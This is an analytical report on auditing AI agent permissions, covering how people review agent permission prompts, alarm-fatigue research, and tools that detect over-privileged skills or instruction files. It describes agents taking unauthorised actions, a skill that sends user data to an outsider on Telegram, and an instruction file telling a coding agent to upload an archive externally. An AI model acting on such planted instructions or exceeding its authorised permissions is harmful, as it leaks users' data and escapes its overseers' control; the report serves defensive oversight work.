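In the most relevant experiment on AI agents, Anthropic tested how well people review Claude Code's permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt did not run anything dangerous.

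143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

The decline is consistent with harmless prompts wearing down attention. But most testers missed the command early on too. If all of them had done as well as the early group, 83% would still have approved it, instead of 86.4%. So whatever built up during the sessions explains only a small part of the misses. Many testers may already have been in the habit of approving prompts, or may not have worried about a test environment that held nothing of theirs.

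The decline could also be due to tiredness or wanting to finish. Every tester saw a stream of ordinary prompts, and Anthropic had no comparison group that saw just as many prompts but more dangerous ones. It also doesn't report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for example by clicking faster. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was promoting auto mode.

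In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Neither figure proves that users are inattentive, because a careful user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than from growing trust.

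Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code asks them to approve, so they are willing to push back. However, people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, while they have little reason to refuse a harmless command. The 13.6% from the experiment is better evidence of inattention than either approval rate, because the right answer in the experiment was clear.

Reviewers could be more or less careful with an audit report than with a permission prompt. A prompt holds up the agent until somebody answers, which encourages a quick click. Reviewers can investigate an audit flag when they have time, but they can also leave it unread, as most of Google's engineers did with the FindBugs dashboard.

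The wording of prompts may matter as much as their number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, in 31 the prompt did not explain what the command would do, and some involved both. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Reading a request carefully helps little if the user can't tell whether it is harmful. A flag that lists three tools but not whose data could leak may have the same weakness.

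### Fewer prompts without more attention

If harmless prompts lead people to miss real risks, removing those prompts should help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested three ways of asking for permission on 113 people from outside the software industry. The participants supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, including buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading private messages.

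| How the system decided when to ask | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| It asked about every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| An AI model allowed some actions automatically | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| It followed rules the participant had written | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The AI model removed eight of the 11 harmless prompts and kept all seven that deserved a refusal, raising the share that deserved a refusal from 39% to 70%. Yet participants who saw only the remaining prompts blocked slightly fewer of the unrequested actions than those who saw every prompt.

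The people who wrote rules did worst. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, and they chose "ask" for 81% of their rules. When the system prompted them about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt. Yan notes that the two figures don't cover quite the same cases, since the rule-writers saw only the actions they had asked to decide on.

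The participants took about 11 minutes on average, which may be too short for false alarms to wear anyone down. Some of the unrequested actions also seemed useful, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of those who saw every prompt approved. The study is still good evidence that a higher share of worthwhile prompts doesn't automatically make people more careful.

### Laboratory alarms with a known share of false ones

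Research on other kinds of alarm is much older. When people ignore alarms after many false ones, psychologists call it the cry-wolf effect, and they often cite Breznitz's 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. In a briefing that draws on this literature, the UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) reports that public warnings become less effective at prompting people to prepare for a hazard when there have been many false alarms about it.

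In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering about a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% answered either all of the alarms or none.

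The best evidence that false alarms cause neglect comes from *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), which reports four experiments with 256 people. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant and had to decide whether to rework a container when an alarm went off. In every version of the task, the alarm system caught 80% of the bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. Only the number of bad containers varied, so the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90%. Each participant received a randomly assigned version, so differences in personality or skill are unlikely to explain the results.

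The table shows what happened when only 10% of the alarms were true.

| Experiment | Could participants check an alarm? | Response to the alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | They acted on about 16% in the second half |
| 2 | Yes, in about 8 seconds | They checked most; nobody ignored 90% or more |
| 3 | Yes, in about 14 seconds | One of 12 people ignored more than 80% |
| 4 | Yes, but with an extra task to do | Three of 12 people ignored more than 90% |

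In the first experiment, ignoring the alarms was reasonable. Participants could not tell true alarms from false ones, and a wrong answer lost them as many points as a right one earned. Someone who ignored every alarm would have been right 90% of the time. Ignoring an alarm can therefore be a sensible response rather than a lapse of attention when people have no other information to judge it by.

When participants could check, the neglect almost disappeared, even though nine out of ten checks found nothing. But checking took time from their other work. In the three versions where at most half of the alarms were true, participants completed an average of 61 orders for chemicals, compared with 75 when they could not check. Some of the neglect returned in the fourth experiment, when they had more to do.

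An agent's maintainer can also check a flag, but this takes about 15 minutes instead of eight seconds, and most maintainers have other work. The fourth experiment is therefore probably closest to their situation, although its participants were students who worked briefly and earned a bonus for performing well.

### Security analysts, air traffic controllers and nurses

Security analysts also sort flags. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) asked people to judge 50 simulated alarms about logins from places too far apart for one person to have travelled between them in the time between logins. They recruited mainly through a university's computing courses and analysed the answers of 51 people. One group saw 25 true and 25 false alarms, and the other saw seven true and 43 false.

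| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms caught, median | 83% | 86% |
| True alarms caught, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Share of escalated alarms that were true, median | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the task, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

More false alarms did not significantly reduce the share of true alarms that people caught. The groups were small and the mean fell by nine percentage points, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect. The clearest changes were that people took longer and passed more harmless alarms to a senior analyst. This is the opposite of the cry-wolf effect, at least over a session of less than an hour. One participant explained that they had escalated extra alarms "so that a threat would not go unnoticed".

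Layman and Roden compare their result with an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock, in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails only when 99% of the emails were harmless. They also cite a study by Dutt and colleagues, in which people trained on alarms that were 52% real attacks later recognised more attacks on the same test than people trained on alarms that were 12% real attacks. Reviewers who still care about finding risks may therefore miss rare ones because they have had little practice at recognising them. In the base-rate example, precision is 4.6%, so 95% of the audit's flags are false, which is between the levels in Layman and Roden's experiment and Sawyer and Hancock's.

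Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, found no evidence of a cry-wolf effect among air traffic controllers. They examined 495 warnings that two aircraft might come too close. Overall, 45% were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58% between control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored more true ones or reacted to them later. Controllers had often redirected an aircraft before the alert sounded.

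The controllers could do this because they were watching the aircraft themselves. Most reviewers of permission flags have no comparable second source. The evidence is also limited. A related conference paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, covers only five centres, and the share of false alerts never approached the 90% or more that a permission audit might produce.

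*Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites studies of hospital patient monitors that found 86% to 99.5% of alarms to be false. Nurses in intensive care face 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, or one every four to ten minutes, and they sometimes ignore alarms or turn them off. According to *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (2018), the US Food and Drug Administration has reported 566 alarm-related deaths.

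Regulators attributed fatal incidents to alarm fatigue, but we can't tell from these cases how many patients would still have died with fewer false alarms, since a nurse may also miss an alarm because another patient needs help. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026) cites a study in which alarm fatigue fell after training. The training also taught nurses to adjust alarms to each patient, which reduced the number of false alarms, so it is unclear whether fatigue fell because of that reduction or because of the rest of the training.

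These studies suggest that false alarms can lead people to neglect alarms, mainly when they can't easily check them or are too busy to. When people have time and good information, even a large share of false alarms may only slow them down.

### Recall multiplied by attention

An audit helps only if it finds a real risk and the reviewers then recognise it. If r is the audit's recall and a is attention, meaning the share of correct flags that reviewers recognise as real risks and act on, then:

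share of real risks handled = r × a

With illustrative values, an audit that finds fewer risks can lead to more repairs.

| Audit | Recall | Attention | Real risks handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 95% | 14% | 13% |
| Narrow | 60% | 60% | 36% |

The 14% is close to the result of Anthropic's experiment, but nobody has measured attention to permission flags, and the 60% is an assumption.

The narrow audit does better if r₂ × a₂ is greater than r₁ × a₁, where 1 stands for the broad audit and 2 for the narrow one. Rearranging this gives the break-even condition:

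a₂ / a₁ > r₁ / r₂

Here r₁ / r₂ is 95 / 60, or about 1.58, so attention has to rise by more than 58%, from 14% to above 22%, to make up for the lost recall. If reviewers already recognised 64% of the real risks flagged by the broad audit, they would handle 61% of all real risks. With the narrow audit, they would handle at most 60%, even if their attention were perfect.

The formula counts all risks equally. If the 35% of risks that only the broad audit finds include most of the leaks of bank details, the narrow audit could handle more risks and still leave the company worse off. The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every kind of risk equally well. If the narrow audit drops flags that reviewers would have misjudged, the fall in recall overstates the company's loss.

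Anthropic's classifier for auto mode illustrates the trade-off between false alarms and missed risks. Its first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of a set of actions that went beyond what users had authorised. A second stage rechecks the actions flagged by the first. With both stages, the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of the unauthorised ones.

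If people reviewed these flags, their attention would have to rise by about an eighth to make up for the lost recall. That seems modest given how many fewer false flags they would see, although Yan's participants did not become more careful when they stopped seeing most of the harmless prompts. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the actual rate could be from about 9% to 30%, and at 30% attention would have to rise by a third.

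### How limited time and fatigue reduce attention

Reviewers may give flags little attention simply because they run out of time. Suppose they can examine only K flags, choose them at random and judge each one correctly. If the audit's precision is p, they will find about K × p real risks. Higher recall at the same precision doesn't increase that number, because the team can't read the extra flags.

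The audit in the base-rate example raises 2,075 flags, which include 95 of the 100 real risks. At 15 minutes per flag, a team with about 73 hours can examine 290 flags, or 14%, and would find about 13 real risks. Suppose a narrower audit raised 483 flags, of which 60 were correct. The same team could examine 60% of the flags and would find about 36 real risks.

This reproduces the two rows of the table without assuming that reviewers are bored or distrust the flags. The narrower audit needs a false positive rate of about 4.3%, down from 20%. The company could also hire more reviewers, or put the flags in a better order so that the team doesn't choose at random. These remedies help only if time limits reviewers' attention, because a reviewer who approves everything out of habit won't find more real risks by working longer.

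*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who gets tired. An automatic guard decides which of 125 actions by a coding agent to send to the reviewer, who judges perfectly until the number of reviews exceeds a set capacity. Each further review lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, until that chance reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous actions through. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous actions through.

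Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue, so it does not show that people tire in this way. It is still useful because two-thirds of the simulated actions should not have run without approval. Most reviews therefore concerned real risks, but they tired the simulated reviewer as much as false alarms did. If people behave similarly, even an audit with high precision could overload its reviewers, and removing false alarms would help mainly by reducing the total number of flags.

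### The case for examining unlikely flags

A flag that is probably false can still be well worth examining. Let p be the probability that the flag marks a real risk, L the loss the company should expect if it leaves a real risk in place, and c the cost of checking. The reviewer should examine the flag if:

p × L > c

Suppose a reviewer costs $80 an hour, so a 15-minute check costs $20. At a precision of 4.6%, checking a flag pays if the expected loss from a real risk is more than about $435. If an attacker has a 2% chance of using a real weakness and would do $1 million of damage, the expected loss is $20,000. Examining each flag is then worth about $920, or 46 times the cost.

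This argument also applies to the flags that the narrower audit leaves out. If its 483 flags are all among the broad audit's 2,075, dropping the other 1,592 saves about $32,000 of review time but leaves 35 real risks undiscovered. Only 2.2% of the dropped flags are correct, but with an expected loss of $20,000 per real risk, examining each flag is worth $440 on average. Even if reviewers recognised only 14% of the real risks among them, each check would cost $20 and prevent about $62 of expected losses on average.

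The narrow audit does better in a model that fixes the team's review time at 73 hours. But reviewing the broad audit's whole list would take about 519 hours, or $41,500, and could prevent far larger losses. On these figures, the company should pay for more review rather than narrow the audit or dismiss it because 95% of its flags are false.

Attackers make the case stronger, because they need only one weakness. If an agent has three real risks and a team handles each with a probability of 36%, independently of the others, it removes all three only about 5% of the time. If the audit had a recall of 95% and the team gave every flag full attention, it would remove all three 86% of the time. A company should therefore raise attention if it can do so without lowering recall.

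Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, explain that designers usually make alarms sensitive because they assume a miss is worse than a false alarm. Misses are also less visible than false flags, as Coverity found with its customers.

High sensitivity does not have to lead to neglect. In experiments by Manzey and colleagues, people with time to check alarms kept checking them when nine out of ten were false. When alarms can't be checked and misses are much more serious than false alarms, the researchers recommend requiring a response to every alarm, as airlines do for cockpit collision warnings. A company could similarly require a written answer to every flag that involves bank details. A busy maintainer then couldn't ignore the flag, but might still answer it carelessly.

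### When checking one flag weakens the next check

The rule p × L > c treats each flag separately. It assumes that a reviewer has the time to check the flag and will judge it correctly, and that doing so does not make the reviewer less careful with the next one. If reviewers recognise only a share a of real risks, and an extra flag lowers their attention to M other flags by an amount d, the condition becomes:

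a × p × L > c + M × d × p × L

The last term is the expected loss from real risks that reviewers miss elsewhere because of the extra flag. For simplicity, all flags in this term have the same precision and expected loss.

Even a tiny effect can matter when there are many flags. If an extra flag lowers attention to each of 2,000 others by 0.01 percentage points, M × d is 0.2. Reviewers would then need more than a 20% chance of recognising a real risk behind the extra flag to offset what they miss elsewhere, before counting the cost of the check. If that chance were 14%, the flag would do more harm than good however large the expected loss L, because L scales both the benefit and the harm.

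Nobody has measured d for permission audits. In Anthropic's experiment, the share of testers who caught the dangerous command fell by about 12 percentage points over roughly 50 prompts. That is about a quarter of a point per prompt, or 25 times the rate in the example. The decline could not continue at that pace for 2,000 flags, though, and a break might reverse it. If the effect were as weak as in Layman and Roden's experiment, the simple rule would be close to correct.

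Weather forecasters have a similar problem. Under the usual rule, a forecaster should warn when the probability of bad weather exceeds the cost of precautions divided by the loss they prevent. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) adds the assumption that fewer people obey warnings as false alarms become more common. The forecaster can then do more good by warning only at a higher probability. The advantage is greatest when users are moderately intolerant of false alarms and the forecaster can often be highly confident that bad weather is coming.

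For the support company, the usual rule would set the threshold at $20 divided by $20,000, so the audit would report any combination with more than a 0.1% chance of being a real risk. If reviewers pay less attention as the share of false flags grows, the best threshold could be higher. How much higher depends on how quickly their attention falls.

A company can test whether frequent flags lead its own reviewers to miss real risks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the person overseeing it notices them. An audit team could similarly add flags from test agents with real weaknesses and count how many the reviewers recognise. If they caught 12 out of 20, the estimated detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 39% to 78%. Repeating the test with longer and shorter lists of flags would show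 whether reviewers catch a smaller share when the list is longer. But the planted flags have to remain rare, because reviewers who see real risks more often than usual may get better at spotting them.

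## Ways to make the audit more precise

An audit raises most of its false flags because its description of an agent leaves out existing limits on what the agent can do. Researchers have tried to fill these gaps by reading more of the agent's code, tracing which components can reach which tools, and running the agent with permissions removed. Other researchers move part of the check to run time or use a language model to filter the flags. Almost any technique that removes false flags can also remove correct ones, so a gain in precision is hard to judge without also counting the real risks that the audit no longer flags.

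### Reading the code as well as the configuration

*λ_A* (Liu, 2026) measures how much a checker of agent configurations gains from reading the accompanying code. The checker's rules look for defects such as a missing model, an empty system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) or a loop of tool calls that the agent has no way to end. Few of these defects concern permissions, but a checker that reads only the configuration file has the same weakness as a permission audit that relies on tool descriptions, because it can't account for anything the file leaves out.

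Liu took 50 errors that the checker had reported in agents on GitHub and inspected the projects by hand. In 23 cases the supposedly missing setting was in the agent's Python code or in an environment variable. Liu then extended the checker to search the Python code for such settings and downgrade an error to a note if it found one.

| Sample | Files read | Correct errors | False errors | Precision |
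|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 errors | Configuration | 27 | 23 | 54% |
| 50 errors | Configuration and code | 27 | 1 | 96% |
| 175 errors | Configuration | 90 | 85 | 51% |
| 175 errors | Configuration and code | 89 | 0 | 100% |

The false errors came from missing information rather than bad rules. When Liu planted 42 faults in working configurations, the original checker found all of them and raised no false alarms on the unmodified files.

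Knowing how an agent's framework (the software library used to build it) behaves can help as much as reading the agent's code. The rule about endless loops at first reported an error in 483 of 835 configurations. After Liu added information about how different frameworks stop their agents, only 88 of these remained errors. Another 95 agents would stop at a step limit, and the framework would stop the other 300. Someone has to update this information whenever a framework changes.

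In the larger sample, the code search also downgraded one error that the audit had reported correctly. The search looks for patterns such as an assignment to a variable called "system_prompt", and a match might belong to a different agent in the same project. A permission audit could make a similar mistake if it found a function that checks recipients but didn't verify that the sending tool calls that function.

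Reading more of an agent's files can also add flags. Agents built with the CrewAI framework define their tools in Python, so an audit of only their configuration files might find no tools and pass every agent.

### Tracing which components can reach which tools

An audit that pools all the permissions in a project assumes that every component can use every tool. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes an analyzer that works out the actual connections between components from the source code. It graphs the project's agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and approval rules. The connections show which components belong to which agent, where control can pass and where data can flow.

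In one example, a research agent can search the web and hand its task to a second agent, which can send email if a person approves. The developer declares the handover as a setting rather than an ordinary function call, so a general code analyzer could miss it. AgentFlow recognises 143 such constructs from five frameworks.

AgentFlow reports a risk when text from a prompt can reach an agent, the agent can reach a sensitive tool, and the agent's data can enter the values it passes to that tool. It flagged 238 of 5,399 projects (4.4%), with an average of about 18 findings per flagged project.

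Two of the researchers checked 100 of the reports and judged 73 correct. In 25 of the 27 false reports, the path existed but led to a tool that they considered harmless. Thirteen of these tools only read local files, seven only read from a database, and five were restricted calculators. The graph therefore showed a real path in 98 of the 100 reports, and better tool labels could have raised the precision from 73% to 97% (73 of 75).

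A permission audit should not copy all of those labels. Private data gets into the model's input when a tool reads a file or a database, so such a tool supplies one part of the lethal trifecta. The audit could safely ignore the five calculators, but it would miss leaks if it also ignored the other 20 tools.

AgentFlow also misses some risks of the kind it is designed to detect. Wang and colleagues examined 100 agents that had powerful tools but no AgentFlow report, and found a risk in nine. Most of these nine ran commands through custom code or acquired tools while running, and AgentFlow didn't detect the connection.

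The graph records approval rules, but the published query still counts a tool as reachable if the path to it goes through an approval. This is cautious, given how often people approve dangerous commands. An auditor could list those paths separately so that reviewers see the paths without approvals first.

### Replaying a task without one of its actions

A graph shows what an agent can reach but not what it needs. SkillScope, the system that Wu and colleagues used to estimate how many skills are over-privileged, tests need by experiment:

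1. It breaks the skill's instructions and scripts down into single actions. A language model picks out candidates, which are actions that don't clearly fit the skill's stated purpose.
2. For each candidate, a model writes user requests that should make the skill perform the action, and creates any files the requests need.
3. The skill runs twice on each request in an isolated environment, once as published and once with the action removed or disabled.
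4. A model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the second run still did what the user asked.

SkillScope confirms an action as over-privileged if the request did not authorise it or the task succeeded without it. One skill records periods of concentrated work and draws a chart of them. It also tells the agent to send the report, with details of the user's computer, to an outsider on Telegram. A user who asks only for the chart would still get it if the skill sent nothing. Sending the report would be legitimate if the user had asked the skill to send it, so each verdict depends on both the action and the request.

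The first step selected 8,328 of the 68,312 skills, and the replays confirmed 6,590 of them. SkillScope dropped the other 21%, which a check without replays would have flagged. Some of these may still be over-privileged, because SkillScope can't confirm an action unless one of its invented requests triggers it. The judge can also be wrong, although it has to cite evidence from the runs.

SkillScope can also rewrite a skill so that it performs a confirmed action only when the user's request calls for it. In a test, this reduced over-privileged actions by 89%, and every legitimate task still worked. But some of the new conditions are only written instructions to the model, so an audit should not clear a flag because of them.

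### Removing one permission at a time

Aletheia, the tool that Shi and colleagues built to test coding agents' instruction files, removes permissions instead of actions. Suppose a developer asks an agent to rename a function, and an instruction file tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside computer first. A language model translates that instruction into three permissions: to read the archive, to run the transfer program and to connect to the outside computer. The test then proceeds as follows:

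1. Aletheia creates a sandbox that allows the three requested permissions and the baseline permissions that the renaming needs. The agent does the task there, and a program tests the resulting code.
2. Aletheia restores the project to its original state and creates a new sandbox without one of the requested permissions.
3. The agent does the same task again with the same instruction file, and the program repeats the tests.
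4. Aletheia checks that the second sandbox allowed less than the first.
5. It puts the permission back and repeats steps 2 to 4 for the next one.

Let C be the full sandbox, C₋ₚ the sandbox without permission p, and A(C) the set of operations that C allows. Aletheia calls p unnecessary if:

- the code from both runs passes the tests, and
- A(C₋ₚ) is a proper subset of A(C), meaning that every operation C₋ₚ allows is also in A(C), but not the reverse.

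The second condition matters because permissions overlap. If the instruction file also included a request for permission to read the whole project folder, the agent could still read the archive after losing the specific permission for it. Passing the tests would then not show whether the agent needed the archive.

A file that requests n permissions takes n + 1 runs, so this example takes four. On harmless files, the whole test took an average of 44 seconds and cost $0.22.

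Removing every permission that Aletheia marks as unnecessary could leave an agent unable to do its task, because each verdict is correct only while all the other permissions remain in place. Suppose an agent has two editing tools, and either can rename the function. Aletheia marks each tool as unnecessary because the agent can use the other, but an agent with neither tool could not do the task.

Testing every combination of 15 permissions would take 32,768 runs. Testing them one at a time takes only 16, if each permission is left out for good when the task succeeds without it and restored when the task fails. If the runs are reliable and extra permissions never make a task fail, the agent ends up with a set from which no single permission can be removed without making the task fail. Of the two editing tools, this method keeps whichever it tests last, so a company should test its most dangerous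 permissions first.

Aletheia flags a permission only when both runs succeed, which avoids some false alarms but also misses some excess permissions. A run can fail because the agent chose a bad plan or used up its eight turns, even if it didn't need the missing permission. If the first run fails, Aletheia can't flag anything in that file.

Shi and colleagues used the same renaming task and the same model for all 399 instruction files. A permission that is useless for renaming a function may be essential for publishing a new version of the software. A company could require an agent to succeed at many different tasks without a permission before calling it unnecessary. That would cause fewer false alarms, but a single run that failed for an unrelated reason would hide an unnecessary permission.

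Tests of whether an agent needs a permission also can't identify permissions that are both necessary and dangerous, such as a mail-answering agent's permission to read mail from strangers.

### Moving a check to run time

Before a task begins, an audit can't know which of an agent's permissions the task will use. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured what happens when a company removes permissions anyway. The study uses 600 tasks from six departments of a fictional company, each labelled with the permissions it needs, and tests three layers of defence:

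- A ceiling limits each department's agents to certain permissions.
- A small language model, the classifier, reads the task description and grants only the permissions it expects the task to need.
- Prohibitions remove one permission from each forbidden pair, such as reading a database and making web requests.

Noyan weighted each permission by its risk. The ceiling alone removed 27.9% of the total weight, and the ceiling and classifier together removed 84.4%. The 84.4% includes permissions that tasks needed, and 23% of the test tasks lost at least one of these.

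The prohibitions added nothing because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. Noyan then removed the classifier to simulate an attacker who had bypassed it. With the classifier gone, the prohibitions applied to everything a department's agents could hold, which is also what a structural audit examines. The prohibitions changed nothing in three departments, and the table shows the other three.

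| Department | Weighted permissions removed | Tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 11.5% | 9 of 150 (6%) |
| Security | 11.5% | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Data and Analytics | 13.6% | 28 of 90 (31%) |

Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not use both permissions in the forbidden pair. One rule, for example, prohibits reading uploaded files together with making web requests. All departments may read uploaded files, so the rule removed the web request permission from every agent in Data and Analytics. The 28 blocked tasks there needed web requests but no uploaded file.

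Noyan proposes enforcing the prohibitions at run time. The system would record which permissions a task had used and block the task from using both permissions in a forbidden pair. Based on the labels, this would have stopped only one of the 57 tasks. Noyan has not tested the proposal, and testing it would require a working agent.

With this approach the agent keeps both permissions, so an attacker who gets around the run-time check can use them. A check that covers one task at a time would also miss an agent that reads a database in one task, saves the data to its memory and sends it out in the next.

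*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) proposes checking a tool's code before a run and the actual values during it. A program analyses the code and lists its effects, such as writing files or using the network. Before each call, the software around the agent compares this list with a policy.

The analysis can't determine which file a tool will write to if the model supplies the file's location with each call. On its own, the analysis has to reject any tool that could write outside the permitted folder. The tool's developer therefore wraps each effect in a small sandbox, which receives the limits for that call and checks the actual location against them. A second analysis verifies that no effect bypasses its sandbox and that the tool's code can't change the limits.

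Adam and colleagues compared four arrangements in three scenarios, each with one version that the user intended and one harmful version.

| Protection | Intended versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox around all the tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis and a sandbox for each effect | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

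Code analysis alone raised its one false alarm when a user wanted the agent to save a key and edit a settings file. It blocked both actions because the tool could have written anywhere.

Three scenarios are too few to estimate an error rate. The researchers also supplied a suitable policy for every call. A company would have to write its own policies or have a model generate them, and a policy that allowed too much would let real leaks through. Tool developers have to change their code, and the company needs proof that a supplier's server runs the version the program analysed. The prototype covers only tools written in Rust, and it limits network access by domain, so a policy that allows a social media site lets a tool publish posts as well as read them.

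### Letting a language model filter the flags

A company could instead ask a language model to dismiss the false flags. The agent in *CodeCureAgent* does this for code warnings, and it classified 30.4% of 1,000 warnings as false. The researchers checked 291 of its classifications and found 91.8% correct. The automatic checks that follow can't detect a wrongly suppressed warning, because suppression removes the warning without changing the program's behaviour, so the tests still pass.

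Dismissing a warning requires stronger evidence than confirming one, because a correct dismissal has to show that no run can trigger the fault, while a single run that does is enough to confirm it. For this reason, the EVIDENT system in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to prepare the check and a sound analyzer to determine the result.

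The model writes a small program, called a harness, that sets up the suspicious code and runs it. The analyzer then works out every value that could occur in the harness. Analyzing the whole system this precisely would take too long, but the harness contains only the relevant part. EVIDENT dismisses the warning only if the analyzer proves that the fault can't occur in the harness.

This can go wrong if the harness leaves out the inputs that cause the fault. For example, an Android sound driver checks that a number is no greater than 16, then uses it to set how many items to copy. A model might treat the number as lying between 0 and 16. But an attacker can supply −(2³² − 17), which passes the check because it is negative. When the program stores it in a smaller variable, it becomes 17, and the driver writes past the end of its memory. An earlier model-based filter and human reviewers had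 missed this bug.

EVIDENT requires the harness to try the full range of every relevant numerical input. It also checks that the harness doesn't later narrow that range or skip part of the path in the original warning, and that the analyzer reaches the suspicious operation. If the model can't produce a harness that passes these checks, the warning stays.

Li and colleagues compared EVIDENT with methods that let the model decide. They used 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of which were real bugs. All the methods in the table used GPT-5.5. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

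| Method | False alarms dismissed | Real bugs dismissed | Precision of remaining warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 of 160 | 0 of 40 | 20% |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 41% |
| BugLens, a model-based filter | 127 | 14 | 44% |
| Codex, a coding agent | 124 | 18 | 38% |
| Codex with instructions to avoid dismissing real bugs | 123 | 11 | 44% |

The methods differ little in precision. A company that compared only the last column might choose BugLens, which dismissed about a third of the real bugs. Codex dismissed fewer of them when told to be careful, but still more than a quarter.

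GPT-5.5 did no better in another test, in which Li and colleagues gave it EVIDENT's harnesses and the analyzer's findings and let it make the final decision. It dismissed four fewer false alarms than EVIDENT did, and it also dismissed four real bugs.

EVIDENT's checks catch common mistakes in a harness but don't prove that the harness includes every dangerous case. EVIDENT lost none of 40 bugs, but its actual loss rate could still be up to about 7%, and 39 of the 40 bugs came from the same detector. It also kept 58 false alarms with GPT-5.5. In 21 of these, a simplified stand-in for another function left out limits that the real function enforces. A permission audit may similarly not know what a tool's server does.

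A permission filter with the same success rates would make a typical audit more precise, but most flags would still be false. In the base-rate example, the audit raised 2,075 flags, of which 95 were correct. Dismissing 64% of the false flags would leave about 813 flags and raise precision from 4.6% to 12%. At 15 minutes per flag, review time would fall from 519 hours to about 203. With Codex's rates from the first test, precision would rise to only about 10%, and the filter would wrongly dismiss about 43 of the 95 correct flags.

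### Which techniques clear the support agent's flag

The support agent's sending tool can reply only to the ticket's owner. The flag on this agent is a false alarm if the record server can open only that owner's record, but correct if it can open any customer's record. A good technique would clear the flag only in the first case.

| Technique | Server opens only the owner's record | Server opens any record |
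|---|---|---|
| Reading the servers' code | Clears the flag | Keeps the flag |
| Dependency graph | Keeps the flag | Keeps the flag |
| Testing need | Finds every tool necessary | Finds the excess only if the permission can be split |
| Run-time rule against opening records and then sending mail | Blocks normal replies | Blocks normal replies |
| Code analysis with a sandbox for each effect | Clears the flag | Can remove the risk |
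| Model decides alone | May clear the flag | May wrongly clear the flag |
| Model prepares, sound analyzer decides | Clears the flag if the proof succeeds | Keeps the flag |

Reading the code is the simplest technique that gets both cases right. The auditor has to read how the mail server looks up the address and how the record server checks the customer number. The sending tool's input fields show that the agent can't supply an address, but they don't show where the server sends the message. If an outside supplier runs the record server and doesn't share its code, the auditor has to keep the flag. EVIDENT's approach has the same limit, since an analyzer can't prove anything about code it doesn't have.

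The graph doesn't help here because one agent holds all three tools, but it would if the company had split the work between a mail agent and a records agent that can't communicate.

A test of need would show that the agent needs all of its tools to answer tickets. In the dangerous case, the test would therefore miss the leak unless the company could separate permission to open the owner's record from permission to open any record. The agent would then succeed on ordinary tickets without the wider permission, and the company could remove that permission. Noyan similarly recommends splitting permission to read a database by how sensitive the data is.

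The run-time rule fails because opening a record and then sending mail is the agent's normal work. Noyan's own rule against combining database access with external email therefore exempts the customer department. Such an exemption lets the agent work but removes the rule's protection in the dangerous case.

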